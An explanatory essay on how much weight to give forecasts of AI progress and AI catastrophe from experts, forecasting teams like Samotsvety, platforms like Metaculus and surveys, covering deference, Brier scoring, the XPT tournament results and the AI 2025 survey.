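# How much weight to give forecasts of AI progress from experts, forecasting teams, platforms and surveys

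## What it means to defer to a forecast, and who forecasts AI

Forecasting AI progress means putting probabilities on future events, such as a catastrophe caused by AI, or the arrival by a given year of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Academics, company heads, tournament forecasters and amateurs all make such forecasts. Their dates for AGI differ by decades, and their estimates of the chance of catastrophe can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Hardly anyone has time to check the reasoning behind even one serious forecast, so most readers have to decide whom to believe.

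In 2022, Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with strong records on other subjects, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people want) at 25% by 2100. A reader replied that forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can register predictions, implied only a 2 to 2.5% chance of a similar catastrophe. The reader asked whether one group knew better or whether such forecasts were too unreliable to put much weight on.

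Some of the gap comes from the questions. Samotsvety forecast a takeover, which people might survive, and set aside worlds in which some other catastrophe comes before advanced AI. The Metaculus figure concerned deaths. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (Tamay, 2021) defined near extinction as a fall in population of at least 10% within five years and at least 95% within 25. Metaculus users also forecast that outcome only indirectly, by answering a chain of questions whose probabilities are multiplied together. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* has shown a 30% chance of a catastrophe of any kind by 2100, a 37% chance that AI is the cause if one occurs, and a 45% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, kills 95% of people. The product is about 5%, and a modest change in any of the three probabilities shifts it.

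Wording probably does not explain all of the disagreement. Samotsvety's eleven members answered one identical question with estimates from 3% to 91.5%. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. People who have thought hard about the subject face the same problem as the reader in 2022. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blogger who had put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33% asked whether to lower that estimate after seeing a tournament's much lower numbers.

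### Three things people call deference

To defer is to move one's probability towards another person's because of who that person is, without having checked their reasons. *Tools for deferring gracefully* argues that everyone has to do this on most important questions, since becoming an expert on even one takes years. In a comment on Clarke's *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), aaron_mai distinguished three things that people loosely call deferring. Suppose someone thinks the chance of an AI takeover is 10% and then hears that Samotsvety's forecast is 25%.

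One option is to adopt the 25% outright. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), the philosopher Adam Elga gives the example of a weather forecaster he trusts so fully that if her probability of rain is 60%, his is too. He is trusting both her information and the way she draws conclusions from it. Elga thinks this kind of trust is seldom reasonable. If the forecaster predicted a rain of eggplants, he would conclude that she had gone mad, and nobody can be certain of having picked a good adviser.

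Elga also considers an adviser whose judgment is sound but whose information is incomplete. If he has secretly seeded the clouds, he should ask what she would forecast if she knew. Similarly, a reader in 2026 who trusts the judgment of forecasters from mid-2022 should not copy their numbers, because those forecasters had not seen ChatGPT or anything after it. The reader should instead guess what they would forecast today.

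A second option is to move part of the way toward the forecast. Giving equal weight to 10% and 25% yields 17.5%. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) describes the standard positions by how much weight people give their own view and the views of others. A steadfast person keeps a weight near one for their own view, a conciliatory person gives substantial weight to others, and a deferential person keeps almost none for themselves.

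The last option is to treat the other person's number as a piece of evidence, like a thermometer reading, and this can move the reader in either direction. Easwaran and colleagues take up a case of two equally qualified doctors who independently settle on the same dose of a drug, one with 97% confidence and the other with 96%. Averaging would make the first doctor less sure. Yet a colleague has just confirmed the answer, so both should become more confident. Their formula for two probabilities p and q is

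pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)),

which takes the doctors to about 99.9%. Put 10% and 25% into it and the answer is 3.6%, lower than either, because the formula counts any probability under one half as evidence against. That would be a strange response to Samotsvety. In its simple form the rule suits people with completely separate evidence, and AI forecasters read many of the same reports.

More generally, how much a forecast should change someone's view depends on how it compares with what they expected to hear. Eli Lifland, a co-founder of Samotsvety, had expected his teammates to be very sceptical about AI takeover. Nearly all of them gave it at least 5%, and this was one of his reasons for taking the risk seriously, even though the team's combined forecast of 25% was below his own 35%.

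People also defer for reasons that have little to do with belief. An employee may plan around the boss's AGI date because the organisation needs a common plan. Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Deferring*, calls this deferring to authority and warns that such working assumptions tend to turn into beliefs without anyone noticing.

### Independent impressions and all-things-considered views

Someone who defers has two probabilities to keep track of. *Independent impressions* (MichaelA, 2021) defines the first, an independent impression, as what a person would believe without adjusting for other people's disagreement. It can draw on other people's arguments if the person finds those arguments convincing. The second, the all-things-considered view, also gives weight to what other people believe, and it is the one to act on.

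Mixing up the two can lead people to count the same opinion twice. Suppose Ruth's independent impression is a 10% chance of takeover and Omar's is 40%, and each regards the other as equally reliable. If they exchange impressions and average them, both arrive at 25%. But suppose Ruth hears Omar's 40% first, moves to 25%, and later tells him "I'm at 25%" without explaining why. Omar takes this for her independent impression and averages it with his 40%, ending at 32.5%. His original opinion now carries three quarters of the weight, because it was already averaged into Ruth's 25%.

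Clarke suspects that this happens on a large scale with AI dates: many people quote a year, but few have worked one out, and all the quoted dates may trace back to about ten people. Clarke proposes that people say whom they are deferring to when they give a number. In practice, it is hard to tell deferring to someone from judging the arguments oneself. Emrik, another commenter on the post, argued that people who think they are responding to technical arguments are often just trusting the speaker, and that the arguments have already been filtered before reaching them.

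Many writers say "inside view" when they mean an independent impression, but the phrase has an older sense in forecasting. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives the example of a team planning a school curriculum. The team takes the inside view if it estimates the time needed from the details of the project and the people on it, and the outside view if it looks up how long similar teams took. As a comment on Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) observed, a person can reason from past cases alone, which is an outside view without deference. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* argues for dropping the phrase "outside view" because people now use it for too many different things.

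### Who makes the forecasts

A few people have worked on AI forecasting for years. Ajeya Cotra built a model of AI timelines based on comparisons with biological brains, and Joe Carlsmith wrote a report on the risk from power-seeking AI. Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote AI 2027, a detailed scenario of the near future, and now revise their forecast dates every few months. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier.

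AI researchers and company leaders know the technology first-hand, and leaders also see the next generation of systems before anyone else. But leaders have a financial incentive to be optimistic. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that publishing papers on one type of algorithm is a different skill from judging where the whole field is heading.

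Superforecasters are people who ranked among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics and economics. Most are generalists, and some work in teams such as Samotsvety, whose members discuss a question and publish a combined forecast.

Open platforms take predictions from anyone with an account. Metaculus awards points for accuracy and combines its users' answers into one number. In prediction markets, people bet by trading contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price of a contract serves as a rough probability of the event.

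In a survey, a large group answers the same questions once or at long intervals. For example, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of published AI researchers in 2023. In a panel, the same people answer questions repeatedly. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, is made up of AI experts and superforecasters.

AI systems are the newest source of forecasts. A language model can search the news and return a probability in minutes, and it can do this for far more questions than a person could.

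These groups overlap a good deal. Lifland helped found Samotsvety, co-wrote AI 2027 and ranked tenth on a Metaculus leaderboard in 2022, so a reader who consults an individual, a team and a platform may be counting his opinion three times.

### What a timeline forecast contains

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some stated level. The simplest way to write one is to list years with the chance of arrival by each. According to 80,000 Hours, Metaculus forecasters in February 2026 gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. That leaves a 25% chance that it arrives between those dates and a 50% chance that it arrives later or never.

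News reports usually give only a forecast's median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. Two forecasters can share a median of 2033 while one gives a 40% chance of the event happening by 2029 and the other gives 5%. For a government deciding whether it needs rules in place by 2029, that eightfold difference matters more than the shared median.

The median is also easy to confuse with the mode, the most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 18% in 2028 and 15% in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later decades. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029 because that is when the running total first passes 50%. Forecast distributions for AI tend to have this shape, with a long tail of later dates.

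AI 2027 shows how a forecast's mode can be confused with its median. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2027, but his median was already 2028. Lifland told the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team had tried to show the most likely timeline, but that it was debatable whether this meant the median or the mode. Several newspapers later compared the old mode with a new median, which overstated how much later the forecast had become. The team's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the Guardian and the Washington Post among them.

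A forecast date also means little without a definition of the event. The Metaculus question sets four conditions, one of which requires a robot to handle physical objects. 80,000 Hours thinks this definition is too strict, because clumsy robots could delay the date until long after AI had learned to do most remote office work, and also too lax, because a system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do that work.

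### Scoring a forecast, and why 2100 is out of reach

Scoring starts with resolution, settling the question by a rule fixed in advance. The Brier score then takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, squares it, and averages over all the questions. Lower is better. Imagine a forecaster who gives three events 90%, 60% and 20%, of which only the first happens:

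- (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36
- (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04

The average is 0.41 / 3, or about 0.14. That beats the 0.25 the forecaster would have scored by answering 50% to everything, and nearly all of the 0.41 came from one miss. Squaring the errors gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is smallest when f equals p.

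Calibration is a narrower test of whether events happen as often as predicted. For example, about one in five events given a 20% chance should happen. A forecaster can pass this test without knowing much. If 30% of the events in a set occur, someone who answers 30% to every question is perfectly calibrated but still gets a poor Brier score of 0.21, because they haven't distinguished the likely events from the unlikely ones.

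Some forecasts about AI timelines can be scored fairly soon. "AGI by the end of 2029?" will have an answer at the end of 2029, but forecasters must wait much longer for questions about 2100. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) includes a question on whether AI will cause any global catastrophe, which is scheduled to resolve on 31 January 2100. Forecasters have little incentive to answer such questions carefully. One Metaculus user joked that the best strategy was to give extinction the lowest possible probability, because if it happened nobody would be left to care about the score. Pablo, a commenter on Tamay's post, replied that even this incentive was negligible, estimating a roughly one in ten thousand chance that a user would be alive in 2100, Metaculus would still be running, and the user would care.

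Waiting until the end of the century would not settle much about which forecast of AI catastrophe was better. A century without a catastrophe is 98% likely on a forecast of 2% and 75% likely on a forecast of 25%, so it would favour the lower forecast by only about 1.3 to 1, even though the Brier scores would be 0.0004 and 0.0625 (lower is better). A catastrophe would favour the higher forecast by more than 12 to 1.

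Anyone choosing between the two numbers now has to rely on proxies for reliability. The obvious one is accuracy on AI questions that have already resolved. Epoch AI found in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast faster gains on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, so benchmark results are some evidence about the longer-term forecasts, though weak evidence. Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, disagree largely about how much benchmarks show about progress towards it, and both could predict next year's results correctly without settling that. Lifland's ranking of sources, published alongside the Samotsvety forecasts in 2022, relied on other proxies: good judgment, time spent on the question and expertise in AI.

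## A starting ranking: judgment, time spent and expertise

Lifland's ranking, from the September 2022 post with the forecasts of Samotsvety, orders the sources he would rely on, when he defers at all, for the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects:

1. Individuals who seem to have great judgment in general and have spent a very long time forecasting AI risk, such as Cotra and Carlsmith.
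2. The combined forecasts of Samotsvety.
3. A combined forecast from superforecasters.
4. Individual AI experts who seem to have great judgment but haven't spent long forecasting AI risk.
5. Everything else, including Metaculus and surveys of AI researchers, to which he gives little weight.

He was least sure about the AI experts with great judgment, and could imagine ranking them anywhere from second to fourth. He also admitted to a bias, because he co-founded Samotsvety and was ranking it above other superforecasters. His confidence in that ranking came from personal experience.

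The ranking covers forecasts of danger, so applying it to forecasts of dates is a stretch. How soon AGI arrives depends on things like the cost of computing power, while the chance of a takeover also depends on whether people can control the systems they build. Even the two people Lifland ranked first are not interchangeable, since Cotra's best-known model is about dates and Carlsmith's report is about danger.

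*Evaluating expertise* distinguishes two ways of assessing an expert. A black-box assessment uses only the accuracy of the person's past predictions. A clear-box assessment looks at qualities that ought to make someone accurate, which helps when the track record is limited or doesn't exist. Lifland's three criteria are clear-box, because nobody in 2022 had a record of forecasting AI catastrophes.

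### What each criterion guards against

Forecasters use "good judgment" to mean skill at turning mixed evidence into a sensible probability on almost any subject. A specialist who lacks it can know a great deal and still draw wild conclusions, for example by treating one clever argument as nearly certain. Outsiders can check a forecaster's judgment from tournament scores. Samotsvety recruited most of its members for their records on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, although some strong forecasters joined through social connections. Lifland cited no such scores for Cotra and Carlsmith, only his impression that their judgment was good.

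Scores are better evidence of a group's forecasting skill than individual hits and misses. When a reader questioned whether Samotsvety should rank above superforecasters, Lifland pointed out that superforecasters had given only a 14% chance that COVID cases in the Delta wave would pass 140,000 a day, which they did. The reader replied that it is easy to find a group's mistakes in hindsight, and that a thorough comparison would choose the questions beforehand.

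Time spent on the question protects against shallow answers. Lifland's main complaint about Metaculus was that it encourages users to answer many questions quickly. He guessed that fewer than 20% of those forecasting AI had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. He thought AI researchers had a similar problem, because they don't regard forecasting very powerful AI as part of their job. Since outsiders can't tell how many hours a forecaster spent, they can look for a written explanation and check whether it addresses the best opposing arguments. Samotsvety did a moderate amount of work by this standard. The team discussed Carlsmith's report section by section over a few weekly meetings, though busy members may have only skimmed it or watched a presentation, and it published its numbers without written reasons.

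Long study doesn't always produce a firm number. Carlsmith wrote in a footnote to his report that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

People also choose which questions to spend time on, and *When should you defer to expertise* repeats Emrik's warning that the best-informed people in a field tend to be those who already believed the field was sound. Someone who thinks AI takeover is a fantasy is unlikely to spend three years estimating its probability. Lifland partly checked for this in Samotsvety by computing a separate forecast for the five members who, before joining, had not been highly engaged in effective altruism, where concern about AI is common. They put takeover by 2100 at 14%, against 25% for all eleven members. But they were slightly more confident than the whole team that transformative AI, meaning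 AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive by then (86% against 81%). Self-selection by worried people would produce this pattern, but five people are too few to show that it did.

Expertise in AI helps forecasters avoid a false picture of the technology, which can lead even someone who reasons well to the wrong forecast. Degrees, jobs and publications make expertise the easiest of the three criteria to check, but they are weaker evidence of forecasting skill than of expertise.

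How much expertise helps depends on the question. In a March 2024 comment, Lifland, who posts as elifland, gave chess as one extreme, where a chess expert is a better person to ask for the best move than a superforecaster. He put short-term geopolitics, where superforecasters earned their reputation, near the other extreme, and did not know where long-range AI forecasts fall between the two. By then he thought that effective altruists often overrated superforecasters. He guessed that 30 to 60% of full-time AI safety staff could become superforecasters if they put in the time. To judge AI risks, he wanted as many people as possible with both AI expertise and a better forecasting record than 90% of superforecasters.

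### Sources that meet two of the three

Cotra had judgment and years of work on the question, but little practical experience of the newest systems. She has since written that she defers heavily on AI timelines to engineers at METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, because she thinks they understand the important arguments as deeply as she does and have far more hands-on experience. Readers who trust Cotra, whom Lifland ranked first, therefore have a reason to give more weight to those engineers too.

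An AI expert with good judgment who has never studied the risk could partly fill that gap with a few weeks of reading. This may be why Lifland found such people so hard to rank. One who had just worked through the main arguments would deserve more weight than one who answered without preparation, even though their CVs would be identical.

People with deep expertise and long study of the question but without good judgment are the most likely to mislead an outsider, because they can answer every technical question and have a published theory to cite. Lifland's list doesn't rank them separately, so they fall into "everything else". A reader can still learn facts and arguments from them while ignoring the probabilities they give.

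The three criteria alone don't easily explain why Lifland ranked superforecasters above AI experts with good judgment, since a typical superforecaster has neither expertise in AI nor long hours spent on AI risk. He was probably comparing a group of superforecasters with individual experts. Combining forecasts helps a group because one person's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. The list has no entry for a combined forecast from a group of AI experts with good judgment, so we can't tell from it whether an individual superforecaster would beat an individual expert of that kind.

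### Track records, interests and arguments

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: each expert's arguments, how many other experts agree with each, how people who know the field rate their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* recommends almost the same list to policy makers, on the grounds that people who cannot assess a claim themselves can still judge which experts to believe.

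Most of what Lifland looked for comes under competence, one of Goldman's five headings. His ranking is itself evidence of competence, since it is one knowledgeable person's opinion of others. It mostly doesn't cover the other four headings.

Goldman thinks a novice can learn something from experts' arguments even without being able to check the premises. If one expert replies to every objection and the other never rebuts anything, that is some sign that the first knows more. He warns that a practised debater can give the same impression through polish alone.

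Counting the experts on each side is riskier. Suppose a first expert endorses a claim H, and write X for that fact. A second expert then endorses it too, which is Y. The odds that H is true should be multiplied by

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

If the first expert is twice as likely to endorse a hypothesis when it is true as when it is false, her endorsement doubles the odds that it is true. If the second expert agrees with her 80% of the time whether she is right or wrong, his agreement multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.8, or 1, so it adds nothing. If he agrees with her 80% of the time when she is right and 40% when she is wrong, the odds double again. Goldman's extreme case is a guru with slavish followers, where how many followers he has is no reason to believe him. The same reasoning applies to people who all took their AI probability from one report.

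Interests matter even when everyone is sincere. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies. Lifland disclosed his own stake in Samotsvety but did not make interests a criterion, though they would be relevant to most of his list. Company leaders are the obvious case, but people who work on AI safety also have careers that look more worthwhile if the danger is large. Cotra and Carlsmith both wrote their reports for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funded work on AI risk. It had an interest in the risk looking large, but it also needed accurate numbers to decide what to fund.

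Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence a novice can get of someone's expertise. His example is a prediction that an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130. Only an astronomer can work this out in advance, but anyone there on the day can see whether it was right. A novice who sees someone repeatedly make such predictions correctly can conclude that the person is an expert without becoming one. If that person trains or vouches for others, the novice can reasonably extend some trust to them too.

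There has been no such day for AI catastrophe. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that, unlike almost every other forecast policymakers see, these probabilities aren't based on a validated model or method. If that is right, Lifland's list could rank its sources correctly and even the best of them could still be bad. Readers can use his ranking to decide which sources to prefer, but not how much to change their own estimates in response.

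Shorter-range AI questions have started to resolve since 2022, and the results don't fully match his order. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts performed about equally well overall. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judged that AI experts had forecast better than superforecasters over the previous 18 months.

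In 2026, Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027 with Lifland and Kokotajlo, listed his reasons for deferring to someone and put track record first. The record has to be in the exact domain, because people who are reliable about their own subject often have wild views on others. His next reason is membership in a group strongly selected for being right. Mathematicians qualify because others can check their proofs, and he is much less inclined to defer to philosophers or sociologists. If someone regularly changes his mind with correct arguments, he also trusts their conclusions when he can't fully follow the reasoning. Finally, he would defer substantially to someone much more intelligent than him and probably honest. He noted that this test can fail, since many of the cleverest people a few centuries ago were superstitious.

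By these standards, Larsen thought superforecasters' forecasts about AI should hardly change anyone's views. They had underestimated progress on benchmarks, and those he had spoken to seemed reasonable but knew little about AI. A critic replied that forecasting AI's effects requires knowledge of the technology, regulation and how technologies spread, and that nobody has a proven record across all three. The critic also thought Larsen was using his own opinions about AI to dismiss people who disagreed with him. Larsen accepted that he was using his own judgment to assess their arguments, and said the test should work that way.

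Larsen's test is sensible for someone who already knows enough to recognise a good argument about AI. Newcomers who apply it will mostly judge arguments to be correct when they come from people they agree with. They would do better to test forecasters on checkable facts, such as what current systems can do, and leave the sweeping arguments aside. Larsen's requirement of honesty also doesn't address forecasters' interests, because the pull Goldman describes affects honest people too.

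### Whom people relied on in practice

In October 2022, a month after Lifland's post, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, a related discussion site, answered a survey, open to anyone, on whom they deferred to about AI timelines. They named their first, second and third choices. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports that the two most common answers were Cotra and "myself", meaning the person's own independent impression. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Kokotajlo, Karnofsky and the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky formed a middle group, well ahead of everyone else. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but not the general pattern.

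These users shared Lifland's preference for individuals who had thought about AI for years. Metaculus and the researcher surveys got less support than Clarke had expected. Clarke approved of this, but cited Lifland for the low weight on Metaculus, so Clarke's approval adds little independent support for Lifland's ranking.

The popularity of "myself" is harder to interpret. One commenter suspected that people like to say they have worked out their own view, and suggested that the survey showed whom people claim to defer to. Respondents also differed on what counted as deferring, so of two people who had each spent an afternoon with Cotra's model, one could have named Cotra and the other "myself".

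In a January 2023 review of AI timelines, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, weighted five judgment-based forecasts by how much its staff trusted them. Eight staff members estimated how likely each source was to be well calibrated on the question. Epoch then scaled each person's answers to add up to one and averaged them across respondents. With three sources, for example, answers of 80%, 40% and 40% would become weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The weights therefore measure trust relative to the other sources on the list, so a weight of 0.40 doesn't mean a source has a 40% chance of being right.

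| Forecast | Average weight | Lowest and highest weight |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 0.14 to 0.40 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 0.17 | 0.05 to 0.47 |
| Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.25 |
| AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, 2022 | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.18 |

The staff disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. Five of the eight gave the most weight to Samotsvety, two to Cotra and one to Metaculus. The highest weight anyone gave Cotra was more than nine times the lowest. Epoch also had staff weigh five models separately. Cotra's model had the highest average weight, 0.50, and staff who trusted her personal forecast also tended to trust her model.

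Epoch's staff and Lifland both rated Samotsvety highly and researcher surveys poorly. They disagreed about Metaculus, which Epoch's staff ranked second, ahead of Cotra, and Lifland put among the sources that deserve little weight. This may be partly because Lifland was ranking forecasts of catastrophe, while Epoch was weighing forecasts of dates. Most of Epoch's respondents also knew Metaculus and Samotsvety well and had relatively high trust in their forecasting ability. Lifland cared more about whether the people answering had studied AI risk, and he thought most Metaculus users had not. How to rank Metaculus therefore depends partly on whether a good general forecasting record matters more than long work on the particular question. Metaculus forecasters had performed well in the past, but Epoch acknowledged that their accuracy on long-range AI questions was unclear.

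## How the sources have scored on AI questions so far

When Lifland and Epoch's staff ranked these sources, they had very few scored AI forecasts to go on. The most careful comparison since then comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They tried to persuade each other as they forecast. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers.

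### Equal overall, unequal on AI

Across those 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by 0.18 standard deviations. That is roughly the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and it could easily be due to chance. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a tournament participant at the 3rd percentile.

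The results on the AI questions were different. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome, and how many times larger the experts' probability was.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
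| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Since the two groups tied overall, superforecasters must have been more accurate than experts on some other topics. Their median forecasts were closer on green technology, for example. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Superforecasters expected less change than experts did in both green technology and AI, which made their forecasts more accurate on hydrogen but less accurate on language models. Their errors on AI may therefore partly reflect a general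 tendency to predict slow change, rather than ignorance of AI.

### What the four AI results are worth

The ratios in the table are likelihood ratios, like those in Goldman's case of two experts. Each is the factor by which an outcome should raise the odds that the experts are a better guide to AI progress than the superforecasters. The product of the four ratios is about 65, so a reader who treated the outcomes as independent would consider the question nearly settled.

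The four outcomes were surely not independent, because a language model good enough to surprise people on MATH was likely to surprise them on MMLU too. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives about a 1 in 32,000 chance that all four would happen, and multiplying the experts' gives 1 in 500, but both groups would probably have given much higher figures if asked about the combination.

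At the opposite extreme, all four results reflect the same surprise. Suppose superforecasters had thought there was a 10% chance that language models would improve very fast, experts had thought 25%, and fast improvement was certain to produce all four results. Seeing all four would then favour the experts by 25 to 10, the same as seeing any one of them. With the tournament's real figures, the four results together would favour the experts by roughly 3 to 1, the typical ratio for a single result.

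There is some evidence of a common cause in participants' forecasts of how fast spending on training AI models would grow. According to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, superforecasters expected growth of 6 to 11% a year and a broad group of experts expected 6 to 20%, while Epoch AI's range was 34 to 91%. Anyone who expects spending to grow slowly will also expect slow gains on every test.

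Still, the Olympiad result added evidence beyond the other three, because it took models that reason at length before answering, which companies didn't learn to train until well after the tournament ended. If we count the three benchmarks as one surprise with a factor of about 2.6 and the Olympiad as a second with a factor of 3.7, the product is just under 10. That is a little generous to the experts, because superforecasters who had already seen the benchmark results would have raised their Olympiad forecast, probably by a larger factor than the experts, since they started lower. A combined factor somewhere between 3 and 10 therefore seems fair.

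A reader who initially thought superforecasters were twice as likely as experts to be the better guide would become 60% confident that experts are the better guide with a ratio of 3, 83% with a ratio of 10, and 97% with a ratio of 65.

These results only compare the two groups with each other. The experts were less surprised than the other group, but they still gave each of the four outcomes less than even odds, and gave the Olympiad gold less than a one in ten chance.

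An earlier contest suggests that the experts' lead is recent. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, had professional superforecasters predict benchmark scores. They expected the best model to get 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was far out in the tail of their distributions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that AI experts underpredicted progress by even more.

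In the contest's second year, machine learning researchers became better calibrated while superforecasters kept guessing too low, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Steinhardt's own forecasts were fairly accurate by then. The next MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. A perfect median would have put each at the 50th. The XPT began the month Steinhardt's first round ended, so its experts may also have learned faster from a surprise. If so, the gap between them and superforecasters could close once superforecasters learn the same lesson.

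### Trend lines and medians

As individuals, neither kind of participant in the XPT beat two rules that require no knowledge of the subject. The first predicts that nothing will change, and the second, trend extrapolation, predicts that existing trends will continue at the same rate. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this result partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

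Readers can easily check any AI forecast by extrapolating the current trend and seeing whether the forecaster has a reason to expect something else. Choosing which trend to extrapolate is harder, and for quantities that grow exponentially, that choice can matter more than anything the forecaster knows.

METR's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. At the start of 2026 the longest on record was 4 hours 49 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra explains that horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Two more doublings would give about 19 hours by the end of 2026. But the recent pace looked faster, and doubling every four months would give about 39 hours. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, which allowed modestly for the faster trend, and by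 early March it already looked clearly too low to her. Traders in Manifold's play-money market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* put the probability of a doubling time under four months at slightly above half.

Some questions have no usable trend at all. Nobody had a series of Olympiad medals to extend in 2022.

The median of the XPT participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th. That gain was more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups, so on these questions taking the median of many people's forecasts helped much more than picking the right kind of person. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend. Taking the median couldn't correct the forecasts about language models, because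 in 2022 nearly everyone erred in the same direction.

### The AI 2025 survey

Most of the XPT's participants did not spend their time thinking about AGI. The best test of people who do is a survey that AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Usable predictions about the end of 2025 came from 421 people, many of whom found the survey through Twitter or a mailing list. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from such machines above 10%.

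| Question | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 = a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
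| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts were good compared with the XPT's, though they looked only a year ahead. They were too low on two benchmarks, too high on one and nearly exact on two.

The combined median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, because it fell between two groups that missed in opposite directions. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, when the previous best was 2%. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that this score already exceeded the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. People who answered after the announcement forecast too high a score.

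The revenue miss was the largest, and it is harder to excuse. AI Digest had given respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was out of date because OpenAI's part of it came from August 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Epoch AI applied that reasoning to a better starting figure of $6.4 billion, but even tripling would have given only $19.2 billion, far short of the actual total, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in the year.

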